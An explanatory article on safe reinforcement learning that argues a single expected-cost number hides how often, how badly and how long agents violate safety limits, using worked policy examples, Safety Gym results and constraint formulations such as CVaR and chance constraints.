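# Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Several Numbers Instead of One Expected Cost

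## What an average cost can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It picks actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

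In safe reinforcement learning, the environment gives a step cost alongside the reward at every step. This cost is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of simulated robot tasks with such costs, in which a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar, displaces a vase or moves too fast. The step cost is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, but some tasks add up several kinds of violation, so one step can have a cost of 2 or more.

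The episode cost C is the sum of the step costs over one episode:

C = c₀ + c₁ + … + c₍T−1₎

where c₀ is the step cost at the first step and T is the number of steps. C varies from one episode to the next even when the policy stays fixed, because the starting state varies, the policy may choose at random among actions, and the environment may respond with some randomness of its own. The expected cost, E[C], is the mean over all the episodes the policy could produce.

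Most of the field then states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Writing R for the return and d for the budget, the task is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei called this framework the de facto standard, and their benchmark did much to make the mean the number everybody reports. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran their tests with a common setting of at most 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25.

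Many theoretical treatments also apply a discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. With a factor of 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as the same cost at the start. Tetteh and Fleming weight every step equally when they evaluate a finished policy, and all the figures below use the same weighting.

The constraint limits only the average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It defines safety as a bound on the expected accumulated cost and gives no guarantee about any single run. The paper also contains a theorem that, with high probability, the average cost of each policy selected during training stays within the budget. A casual reader could mistake this for a promise that most episodes are safe. Researchers can't observe the average directly, so they estimate it by taking the mean cost over a finite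 number of episodes.

### Frequency, severity and persistence

The average cost does not show how often episodes are unsafe, how bad the unsafe ones are, or how long a violation lasts. A separate quantity describes each of these.

The natural measure of frequency is the zero-violation probability, P(C = 0), which is the share of episodes in which nothing unsafe happens. One minus this probability is the frequency of unsafe episodes (C > 0).

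An episode is unsafe if it enters an unsafe state even once, and over budget if its total cost C exceeds the budget d. If the budget is 25 and a robot spends ten steps in a hazard zone, the episode is unsafe but within budget. The two coincide only when the budget is zero, yet the literature uses very similar names for both. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), on a task where a cart balances a pole, counts an episode as unsafe as soon as the pole tilts past 9 degrees. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines "violation rate" as the share of training episodes whose total cost passes the threshold. *CSPO* (2026) defines "violation frequency" as the share of training epochs whose *average* episode cost is above the limit. Under that measure, an epoch in which a few episodes go badly wrong can still count as safe, because the average can stay within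 the limit. A reported violation rate of 5% could be any of these three measures, so readers need to find out which one it is before comparing it with other results.

Severity also has two measures. Conditional severity, E[C | C > 0], is the mean cost among unsafe episodes only. Tail severity, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of all episodes. Tetteh and Fleming take α = 0.1 and evaluate each policy for 100 episodes, so their estimate is the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes.

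Conditional severity is the average over all unsafe episodes, whether there is one or all hundred are unsafe, while CVaR is the average over a fixed share of episodes, here the worst 10%. If fewer than 10% of episodes are unsafe, CVaR also includes some safe episodes, which lower the average.

The usefulness of CVaR also depends on how it is defined. A common textbook version, given by Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, takes the cost at the 90th percentile and averages all episodes that cost at least that much. This works well for costs that vary smoothly. But if 90 episodes in 100 cost nothing, the 90th percentile is zero, every episode costs at least that much, and CVaR equals the plain mean. Tetteh and Fleming use a version that averages over percentiles instead, which handles such ties correctly. For policies that incur no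 cost in most episodes, which are the ones of most interest here, the choice of formula can determine whether CVaR adds any information beyond the mean.

Neither kind of severity measures violation depth, which is how far a signal goes past its limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots, gives the example of a contact force with a limit of 200 newtons. Peaks of 201 and 500 newtons both break the limit, and a 0/1 cost is the same for both. Measuring depth requires a graded step cost or a separate measurement.

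Persistence is how long violations last. The simplest way to measure it is by the mean or maximum length of unsafe streaks, which are unbroken sequences of unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues give an example of two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total cost, but the longest streak is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. They say a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones, which is plausible for many physical systems but certainly not all.

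Other measures of persistence use different units of time. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) slides a window of 1,000 steps along the record and reports the highest share of unsafe steps in any window. *CSPO* measures "time to safety", the number of training epochs between the start of a violation and the return to the limit. Time to safety measures how quickly learning recovers, so a policy could score well on it and still stay in danger for minutes in any given episode.

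### What the mean is made of

The expected cost, the frequency of unsafe episodes and the conditional severity stand in a simple relation. Sort all episodes into clean and unsafe ones. The mean over all of them is the mean of each group, weighted by the group's share:

E[C] = P(C = 0) × 0 + P(C > 0) × E[C | C > 0]

The clean group contributes nothing, which leaves

E[C] = P(C > 0) × E[C | C > 0].

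Expected cost is the frequency of violations times their average severity. *SafeVLA-Bench* applies the same identity to the depth of violations, so its index of violation severity equals the probability of an unsafe run times the mean score among unsafe runs.

When step costs are 0 or 1, the second factor splits again. The cost of an episode is then its number of unsafe steps, and every unsafe step belongs to exactly one streak. Take a set of unsafe episodes, count all their streaks and count all their unsafe steps. Then

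steps per unsafe episode = (streaks per unsafe episode) × (steps per streak).

The last factor is the mean streak length pooled over all episodes, which is the total length of all streaks divided by the number of streaks. Averaging within each episode first gives a wrong answer. Suppose one unsafe episode has a single streak of ten steps and another has ten streaks of one step. Together they have 20 unsafe steps in 11 streaks, so there are 5.5 streaks per episode and about 1.82 steps per streak. The product is 10, which is the correct mean number of unsafe steps per episode. The average of the two per-episode means is 5.5 steps, and 5.5 × 5.5 is 30.25, about three times the correct value.

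So for 0/1 costs

expected cost = (share of unsafe episodes) × (streaks per unsafe episode) × (mean streak length).

The mean cost is the product of three factors, but it does not determine them. A mean of 10 fits any three numbers that multiply to 10, as long as the streaks fit into the episode. A change in the mean is ambiguous for the same reason. If the mean halves, the policy may have become unsafe half as often, or just as often but for half as long, or one factor may have got worse while another improved by more.

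This is not only a theoretical possibility. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods for policies that adapt to a new task from their own history, without retraining. The baseline is Safe AD. The newer method, A-Lag, makes actions with high predicted cost less likely after an episode has gone over budget. The team measured how often each method went over budget and also the mean excess, which counts zero for episodes within budget. The identity carries over to this case:

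E[max(0, C − d)] = P(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d].

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit, A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%. The mean excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because over-budget episodes overshot by about 12 under A-Lag and about 6 under Safe AD. A-Lag's correction caused part of its larger overshoot. Switching the correction on lowered the rate of over-budget episodes from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23, so whether it made the robot safer depends on the measure used.

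On HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, A-Lag had the lower mean cost of the two. It went over budget more often (15.8% against 12.3%), but by less each time. These are averages over only three seeds (independent training runs), so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution. Kwon and colleagues also drew a new budget for each test deployment, which further weakens the link between mean cost and compliance, because a cost of 20 can be within one budget and over another.

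### Four policies with the same mean

Policies with the same average cost can differ widely, as an artificial example shows. Four policies each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25.

Policy A has ten isolated unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has ten consecutive unsafe steps in every episode. Policy C has 90 clean episodes and ten with 100 isolated unsafe steps each. Tetteh and Fleming use the same episode costs as Policy C to show that a policy can satisfy the constraint while one episode in ten incurs four times the budget. Policy D has 99 clean episodes and one in which every step is unsafe.

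| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zero-violation share | 0% | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| Over-budget share | 0% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| Conditional severity | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Streaks per unsafe episode | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Mean streak length | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Longest streak | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

All four satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and a results table with a single cost column would show them as equal. The second and third rows show that their ranking depends on whether a paper counts unsafe episodes or over-budget ones. D has the largest share of clean episodes, while A and B have the smallest. However, A and B have no over-budget episodes, and C has the largest share of them.

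CVaR distinguishes C from A (100 for C, 10 for A), which the mean could not do. It does not distinguish C from D, because in both cases the ten worst episodes contain the entire cost. Conditional severity does, since it is 100 for C and 1,000 for D. But under D it is based on one episode in a hundred, and another 100 episodes might include none with any cost, which would leave conditional severity undefined.

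A and B look identical until the rows on streaks. Both cost ten in every episode, so no statistic computed from episode costs can tell them apart. To separate them, an evaluator needs the record of individual steps and a measure that works at the right scale. In a rolling window that spans a whole episode, 1% of steps are unsafe under both policies. In a ten-step window, the highest share of unsafe steps is 100% under B but at most 50% within any episode under A, because isolated steps can fill at most every second place. The overall share of time spent unsafe doesn't separate them either. With episodes of fixed length and 0/1 costs, it is the mean divided by 1,000, so all four policies score 1%.

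The mean does limit the share of episodes that can be unsafe. No episode here can cost more than 1,000, so if the mean is 10, at least 1% of episodes are unsafe. The share can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, with D at one end of this range and A and B at the other. The range narrows when the mean is small. An unsafe episode costs at least 1, so if the expected cost is 0.02, at most 2% of episodes are unsafe.

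An expected cost of exactly zero is unambiguous. Because costs cannot be negative, it means that the policy is unsafe with probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to argue for a zero budget, and objects that any positive budget permits some violations and introduces an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. But learning under a zero budget is difficult. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a related requirement, a limit at every step, as hard to train for, and notes that engineers often enforce it with an external safety filter instead. A finite test also cannot confirm that the true mean is zero, since a policy that fails in one of every two hundred episodes on average is fairly likely to complete a hundred without failing.

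### Which policy is safest

Which policy is safest depends on the harm the cost represents. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robot arms with torque limits, where exceeding a limit even once can damage the hardware beyond repair. If every breach does that, A and B wreck the arm in every episode, C in ten out of a hundred, and D in one out of a hundred. D is then the safest by far, even though it has the longest violation and the highest conditional severity.

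Suppose the violation is an overheating motor that recovers as soon as the load drops but burns out after five unsafe steps in a row. A and C never damage it, B destroys it in every episode, and D destroys it in one episode out of a hundred. C is then among the safest despite its bad tail. If the harm is instead a dose that the body or the machine tolerates up to a total of 25 per episode, A and B are harmless, while D exceeds the limit in one episode out of a hundred and C in ten.

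The mean is exactly right for one kind of harm, where every unsafe step does the same damage regardless of what came before it. Total damage is then proportional to total cost, and the four policies are equally bad. A fixed fee for each minute over a limit works like this. If harm grows more than proportionally with cost, the four policies are no longer all equally bad. When harm is the square of the episode cost, for example, the average harm is 100 for A and B, 1,000 for C and 10,000 for D.

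Risk analysts faced this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed defining risk as a "set of triplets", usually read as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, each listed separately. A discussion paper from SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, notes that many consider the product of frequency and consequence inappropriate for rare events with very high damage, and gives the nuclear sector as an example. Policy D poses the same kind of risk on a small scale. Someone who accepts A but refuses D can do so consistently, because they consider the thousandth unsafe step of an episode worse than the first, and an expected cost cannot represent that difference.

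## Safety Gym and the case for one expected-cost number

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019. A simulated robot on a cluttered floor has to move to a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of positions. The robot can be Point, which only turns and drives, Car, which has two separately driven wheels, or Doggo, which has four legs. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty, two of which include unsafe objects, so there are 18 environments with constraints. The simulator rearranges the floor at the start of every episode, so a policy can't succeed by memorising one layout.

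The unsafe objects are hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. Safety Gym gives a separate cost signal for each kind, plus an aggregate. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used only the aggregate, in 0/1 form. A step in which the robot hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard zone therefore has the same cost as a step in which it clips the edge of the zone. The 0/1 cost discards some information about severity before any averaging.

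Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor by Ji and colleagues, keeps most of this design. It adds new robots, speed limits, camera-only tasks, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms, which the team compared across 54 environments. It still defines safety as keeping the expected total of each cost at or below a threshold.

### What Safety Gym measures

Ray and colleagues tracked three numbers during training. The first two, mean return and mean episode cost, describe the current policy. The researchers compared the mean episode cost with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The third number, the cost rate, is the sum of all step costs since training began, divided by the number of steps taken. It measures how much unsafe behaviour happened while the agent was learning, which matters if a robot is to learn in the real world.

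With 1,000-step episodes, a cost rate of 0.025 means the average training episode used exactly its budget of 25. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so a run at that rate contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

The team called the choice of cost rate potentially controversial but defended it because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because the rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also counted every cost, not just the part above the budget, because "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". This is the key assumption behind the single number. Policies A to D in the previous section have equal sums, but whether they carry equal risk depends on the kind of harm.

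Ray and colleagues conceded that a training run with wild swings in cost can be clearly worse than a steady run with the same cost rate. They did not extend the point to the episodes of a finished policy, where it applies just as well.

They also preferred a constraint to a general trade-off between objectives because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. If so, costs within the budget shouldn't matter much, which is in some tension with counting every cost. Yet under their ranking rule, if two runs both satisfy the constraint and have equal returns, the one with the lower cost rate ranks higher.

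### Why a limit, and why on the mean

*Safety Gym*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, explains the choice of constraints with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training process raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out before training which fine will produce a desired level of safety. If the fine is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

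These are good reasons for keeping cost separate from reward and limiting it, but they don't explain why the limit should be on the mean. Ray and colleagues mention that one could instead limit CVaR, the cost at each state, or the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. They leave the choice to whoever uses the environments. In their own experiments they limited the mean, the usual choice in the CMDP framework.

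### How the algorithms use it

The best argument for the mean comes from the algorithms. The most common type, the Lagrangian method, automates the adjustable fine. Writing θ for the weights of the policy network and λ ≥ 0 for the fine, called the multiplier, it works with the quantity

L(θ, λ) = E[R] − λ (E[C] − d).

Training alternates between two steps. One changes the policy to increase L, and the other changes the multiplier:

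λ ← max(0, λ + η × (mean episode cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. The fine rises while the mean cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

The only safety information the multiplier update uses is the gap between the mean cost and the budget. Policies A to D all have a mean cost of 10 against a budget of 25, so the gap is −15 and the multiplier falls by the same amount for each, even though policy C goes over budget in one episode out of ten and policy A never does. The policy step also uses the expected cost, so the method does not favor either of two policies with the same mean return and mean cost.

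The cases below test the following algorithms:

- TRPO and PPO are general training methods with no constraint. TRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and PPO achieves something similar with simpler calculations.
- SAC, also unconstrained, learns from a store of past steps and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied.
- PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian add the multiplier described above to those three methods.
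- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) is a version of TRPO that builds the cost limit into every update and calculates the penalty from scratch each time, using approximations of how return and cost change near the current policy.
- FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space) first works out the best constrained update without regard to the network, then fits the network to it.

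Safety Gym clearly ranked some of these algorithms. Ray and colleagues scaled each measure so that unconstrained PPO scored 1, and averaged over all 18 environments with three seeds each. CPO's excess cost was 0.593, compared with 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned a much higher return (0.784, against 0.24 and 0.331), but the team ranked any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it. This overturned an earlier result that had favoured CPO. A single cost number is enough for this comparison because the gap is too large to require a finer measure.

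"Excess cost" here means the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the budget, not the mean of each episode's excess. Policy C has zero excess cost because its mean of 10 is within the budget. But one episode in ten exceeds the budget by 75, so its average excess per episode is 7.5.

### What the mean makes easier

Expected cost obeys a Bellman equation, the relation on which most of reinforcement learning rests. Let V(s) be the expected remaining cost from state s. Then

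V(s) = E[c + V(s′)],

where c is the cost of the next step and s′ is the state that follows. The agent can therefore learn the expected remaining cost from individual steps, in the same way as it learns expected reward, and it can ignore what happened earlier in the episode. The probability of going over budget doesn't work like this. An episode that has used 24 units of a budget of 25 is much closer to the limit than one that has used none, even if the robot is now in the same place. An algorithm that limits this probability has to keep track of the running total.

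The mean is also linear in how often the policy visits each situation. If N(s, a) is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s, then

E[C] = Σ N(s, a) × c(s, a),

and the expected return has the same form, with rewards in place of costs. When there are finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that policies can achieve are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear balance equations. Maximising return within the budget is then a linear programme, a type of problem that mathematicians understand very well. In particular it has a dual. As long as some policy meets the budget, there is a value of λ at which the highest achievable L equals the highest return achievable within the budget. This is why searching for the right fine is a sensible way to solve the constrained problem. Neural networks break the exact guarantee, because they can't represent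 every policy and training may not find the best one, but the method still works fairly well in practice.

However, the same linearity lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. For example, an agent could choose at random before each episode between a policy with a cost of 0 and a policy with a cost of 100, using the second with probability 25%. Its expected cost is 25, which satisfies a budget of 25, although one episode in four has four times that cost.

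A more practical argument is that the mean can be estimated from few episodes, though this is much less true when costs are rare and large than when they are spread evenly across episodes. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs its simulations on graphics processors, averaged the cost of each final policy over 128 episodes. For policy A, which costs 10 in every episode, one episode would be enough. For policy D, which costs 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred, about 28% of 128-episode samples will contain no unsafe episode and give an estimate of zero, while about 4% will contain four or more and give an estimate above 25.

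Differences between training runs add to the problem. Tomilin and colleagues found that the margin of error on final scores, averaged over reward and cost, fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Safety Gym's results used three seeds. Reporting other statistics alongside the mean requires no extra simulation, because the episode costs are already logged. But estimates of rare events are noisier, so making them as reliable as the mean can take many more episodes.

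### Writing severity into the step cost

Defenders of the mean can also argue that it reflects the costs the designer assigns, so designers should assign higher costs to worse violations. Ray and colleagues make a general claim of this kind, that designers can express a vast range of constraints through suitable cost functions.

CRAX does this in several tasks. In one, a walking robot has to avoid hazard zones, and the cost grows with the square of how far its foot goes into the zone. In another, a humanoid has to stay below a low ceiling, and the cost grows with how far it rises above the limit. Unlike a 0/1 cost, these costs reflect how large each violation is.

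Changing the step cost also changes what the budget means. At the easiest level of both tasks, even PPO, which ignores costs, finished within the budget of 25, and Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the limit has no effect there. Twenty-five units of squared depth can be a much looser limit than 25 unsafe steps, so a designer who changes the step cost needs to reconsider the budget too.

Re-weighting the step cost changes which policies tie on expected cost, but it can't prevent ties, because the evaluation still averages each episode's total cost over episodes. If the step cost is the number of newtons above the 200-newton limit on contact force from the previous section, a contact at 201 newtons has a cost of 1 and a contact at 500 has a cost of 300, so 300 light contacts count the same as one heavy one. If the excess is squared, it takes 90,000 light contacts to equal the heavy one.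 With either step cost, a policy with a total cost of 3 in every episode has the same mean as one with a total of 300 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest.

A more powerful version lets the cost of a step depend on what has already happened in the episode. Suppose an unsafe step has a cost of 2k + 1, where k is the number of earlier unsafe steps in the episode. The costs are then 1, 3, 5 and so on, and they add up to n² for an episode with n unsafe steps. The mean of this new cost is the average squared harm from the previous section, which separates policies C and D from A and B. If instead the first unsafe step has a cost of 1 and later steps have none, the mean is the share of unsafe episodes. So the mean can reflect a very wide range of ways to score how bad an episode was, if the policy can observe the running total.

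This is a serious argument for using the mean as a training objective, but a weaker one for reporting only the mean, because the designer has to know in advance how harm grows with each further violation. A reader who disagrees with the designer's assumption can't recover the frequency and severity of violations from the published figure.

### Probability times consequence

Engineers have long debated the same question about accidents. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, defines the risk of a single scenario as its probability multiplied by its damage, for instance in euros per year, which is its expected cost. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this equates a rare, severe accident with a frequent, mild one. A 1% yearly chance of losing €1 million and a certain yearly loss of €10,000 both have an expected cost of €10,000 a year. A firm with €500,000 in reserves could cover the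 certain loss for decades, but a €1 million loss would bankrupt it.

Kaplan and Garrick object only to treating the expected value as the whole of the risk. Anyone can still calculate that value, and other measures of risk, from their triplets.

Probability International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), a polemic on a campaign group's website, complains that science students learned to treat probability and consequence as interchangeable, and to regard anyone who disagreed as irrational. People who fear rare disasters more than probability times consequence implies may well be misjudging the probabilities. But they may also care about more than the average, which is not irrational.

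Defenders of a single expected cost can reply that many harms are small, frequent and additive, like the fixed fee in the previous section, and that the mean is the right figure for those. Suppose a warehouse runs its robots for 10,000 episodes and every unsafe step leaves a scratch that costs the same to repair. Policy A causes 100,000 scratches. Policy D also causes about 100,000, usually within about 10,000 of that figure, because the rare bad episodes largely average out. The owner pays the total bill and has little reason to care how the scratches were distributed across episodes. Over 100 episodes, the two policies would look very different, because D would cause no damage 37% of the time and at least 1,000 scratches otherwise.

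The reply holds only if the harms add up and no single episode can be bad enough to end the series. Nudging a vase or clipping a hazard zone plausibly meets both conditions. The mean suits the objects in Safety Gym much better than the dangers they represent, because the harms that Ray and colleagues use to motivate their work mostly don't meet these conditions. They write that robots working with people should never injure them while exploring, and that systems managing power grids should not damage critical infrastructure.

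### Practice in 2026

Eckel and colleagues note that most benchmarks compare the return and cost of the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues largely do the same. They describe a limit on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach, call a policy safe if its mean cost is below 25, and list the lack of other safety definitions as a limitation of their work. But they also add a measure of safety during training, called cumulative violation. At each point in training, they take the current policy's mean episode cost, subtract the budget, and count negative results as zero. They then average this excess over the run and divide it by the budget. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget.

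Cumulative violation addresses the weakness that Ray and colleagues admitted in the cost rate. Suppose one run has a steady mean cost of 25, and another spends half its time at 0 and half at 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the cumulative violation is 0 for the steady run and 0.5 for the other. The measure separates them by ignoring costs within the budget, which Ray and colleagues had argued against.

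The new measure changed how safe the methods appeared on several tasks. Tomilin and colleagues reported it for four methods: PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, P3O (which raises its penalty as violations continue) and PPOPID (which adjusts the multiplier with a controller designed to reduce overshoot). On a task where a humanoid has to run below a speed limit, all four ended within the budget, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. FOCOPS's result is less impressive because it barely learned the task. PPOPID and PPO-Lagrangian finished with similar results, but PPOPID exceeded the budget less during training on every task where either method exceeded it.

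Cumulative violation is still computed from a mean over episodes, so a policy like C, with one episode in ten at 100, adds nothing to it. It also combines the size and length of a violation into one number, just as expected cost does within an episode. A run that spends half its time at a mean cost of 50 and a run that spends a quarter of its time at 75 both score 0.5.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which explicitly limits its guarantee to the expected cost, shows how much researchers can prove about that mean. Because the environment's dynamics are uncertain, the algorithm samples many possible models of them and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below a slightly tightened budget in every model. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the real system, and the proof bounds how much the expected cost can differ between the two.

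The team also tested a version of the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a hard crash counted for more than a scrape. Across three seeds, the method stayed within its limit while improving on its starting policy. The team says an important direction for future work is to set limits at each state instead of on the expected total.

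## Limits on the chance of any violation

If a robot arm breaks the first time it exceeds a torque limit, its owner needs to know how often that happens, and the average number of unsafe steps doesn't measure this. Some researchers therefore limit and report P(C > 0), the probability that an episode contains any violation.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to budgets more directly. They train simulated humanoids to walk within limits on speed, joint torque and the force of each foot on the ground. They argue that a budget suits things a system uses up, such as fuel, whereas a foot landing too hard is a sign that the gait is getting worse.

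### Seven ways to write the constraint

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common safety constraints and prove how they relate to each other. The table shows five of them and the policies from the first section that satisfy each one. Policies A and B have ten unsafe steps in every episode, C has 100 in one episode out of ten, and D has 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred. The limits of 0.025 and 5% are examples.

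| Constraint | Condition | Policies that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | A, B, C, D |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.025 for every t | D, and the others if their unsafe steps are spread evenly over time |
| Joint chance constraint | P(C > 0) ≤ 5% | D |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | A, B |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | none |

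The survey's other two constraints are close variants of those above. One limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is the expected cumulative cost when a step costs 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The other limits the cost at each step almost surely, meaning with probability one, and that limit can change over time, like the speed limit along a road.

A designer who limits the share of unsafe episodes would accept D and reject A, while one who limits the total cost of every episode would do the opposite. D also satisfies the limit on expected cost at each step, because only one episode in a hundred is unsafe at any step. A limit at every step is therefore not strict if it applies to an average.

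Wachi and colleagues link the chance constraint to expected cost through the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the steps of an episode with 0/1 costs, this gives

P(C > 0) ≤ P(c₀ = 1) + P(c₁ = 1) + … = E[C].

If the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most 0.05, at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can therefore replace a limit on the chance of any violation. Wachi and colleagues call this kind of replacement a conservative approximation, because every policy that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original one. This guarantee only holds if all steps have equal weight, because with discounting a late unsafe step adds very little to the sum but still makes the whole episode unsafe.

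They also show that an almost-sure limit on cumulative cost is equivalent to a limit at each step. The agent starts with the full budget, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and must never incur a cost larger than what remains. This works if the policy can observe the remaining budget. They convert the limit on expected cumulative cost in a similar way, but the resulting limits at each step depend on the policy's expected costs, so a designer can't set them in advance.

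Few algorithms address the joint chance constraint, despite its appeal. The survey lists more than twenty works on expected cumulative cost and four on joint chance constraints. Wachi and colleagues describe problems with joint chance constraints as quite challenging to solve directly, and note that most researchers rely on approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics.

### What a budget of 25 permits

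Markov's inequality shows how much an expected-cost limit restricts the distribution of episode costs. For any positive number k, the episodes that cost at least k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the mean. The other episodes contribute zero or more, so

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

With a budget of 25, up to 2.5% of episodes can cost 1,000, meaning every step is unsafe. Up to half can cost 50. As many as 96% can be over budget, since a policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of 24.96. For k = 1, the inequality gives only P(C ≥ 1) ≤ 25, which does not restrict the probability at all. A policy that takes one unsafe step in every episode has a mean cost of 1, which is only 4% of the budget.

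If the smallest possible non-zero cost is 1, a budget of 0.01 allows at most 1% of episodes to be unsafe. But when a step cost can be arbitrarily small, like the squared depth that CRAX uses in one of its tasks, even a tiny budget doesn't limit how often violations occur.

Such a budget also rules out many policies that a direct limit on the frequency of unsafe episodes would allow. Policy D is unsafe in exactly 1% of episodes, but its expected cost is 1,000 times the budget of 0.01. The bound is exact only if every unsafe episode contains a single unsafe step. A designer can avoid this problem by using the step cost from the previous section that is nonzero only at the first unsafe step in each episode.

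### What happens to return

Very small budgets can make training unstable. Suppose a Lagrangian method with a budget of 0.01 updates its multiplier after every 100 episodes, and one of those episodes has 1,000 unsafe steps. The mean cost is 10, so the multiplier rises by 9.99η, where η is the step size. Each later batch without violations lowers it by only 0.01η, so undoing the increase takes 999 such batches. In the meantime, the policy may learn to avoid anything that looks risky, including the task.

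Milosevic and colleagues take a different approach. Their method gives each step a continuation probability,

α = exp(−λc),

where c is the step cost and λ sets how strict the method is. An imaginary process continues with this probability after each step, and the agent gets credit for reward only while the process is running. The actual simulation doesn't stop. With λ = 0.9, one step with a cost of 1 reduces the credit for that step and everything after it to 41%, and a second reduces it to 17%.

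The survival probability is the chance that the process is still running at a random time, which averages about 100 steps into the episode with a discount factor of 0.99. When λ is tiny, this probability is roughly 1 minus λ times the expected discounted cost, so it contains the same information as the mean. When λ is very large, a single violation ends the process, so the survival probability becomes the chance of no violation by that time. Raising λ therefore moves the method gradually from an average-cost criterion to a limit on the chance of any violation. At λ = 0.9, it is already close to limiting the chance of any violation. Over a whole episode, the chance of survival would be about 0.01% for policies A and B, 90% for C and 99% for D, almost exactly their shares of episodes without a violation.

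Milosevic and colleagues tested several fixed values of λ on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a SAC-based version of their method. In HalfCheetah, the agent has to run below a speed limit, and in CarButton, it has to drive to the correct buttons in a cluttered room.

| λ | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost | CarButton return | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,797 | 975 | 11.3 | 232 |
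| 0.05 | 2,918 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 77.4 |
| 0.1 | 2,868 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 2,817 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 2,766 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 137 |

On HalfCheetah, obeying the speed limit at all reduced the return by two-thirds. Going from fairly strict compliance (a mean cost of 2.2) to very strict compliance (0.3) reduced it by only a further 5%. Even so, a mean cost of 0.3 implies only that at most 30% of episodes were unsafe.

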